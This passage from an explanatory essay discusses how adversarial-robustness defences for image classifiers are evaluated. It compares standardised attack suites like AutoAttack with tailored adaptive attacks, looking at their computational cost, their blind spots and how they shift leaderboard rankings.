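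Suites also make results comparable. If an expert spends a month attacking one defence and an afternoon attacking another, the difference in accuracy partly reflects the time spent. A tailored attack can also take much more computation. PGD at the highest settings Zhang and colleagues mention (400 steps with 100 gradients each) needs 80,000 passes per image, about eight times as many as AutoAttack's usual run on a deterministic network.

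But comparable robustness figures can all be too high, and by different amounts. AutoAttack's designers tested it on four of the thirteen defences, and on two of them it only partly succeeded where Tramèr and colleagues succeeded completely. The suite also can't be applied directly to a defence that rejects suspicious images. *Auto-ART* cites a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It lists the reliability of fixed suites among the field's open disputes because new attacks can change leaderboard rankings.

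Tramèr and colleagues want defence papers to concentrate on adaptive attacks and move the rest to an appendix. This advice makes sense for a new kind of defence, especially one with randomness, a detector or an unusual output layer. It matters less for another adversarially trained network with ordinary layers, because AutoAttack's attacks already have usable gradients to follow and a shared test makes small improvements easier to compare.
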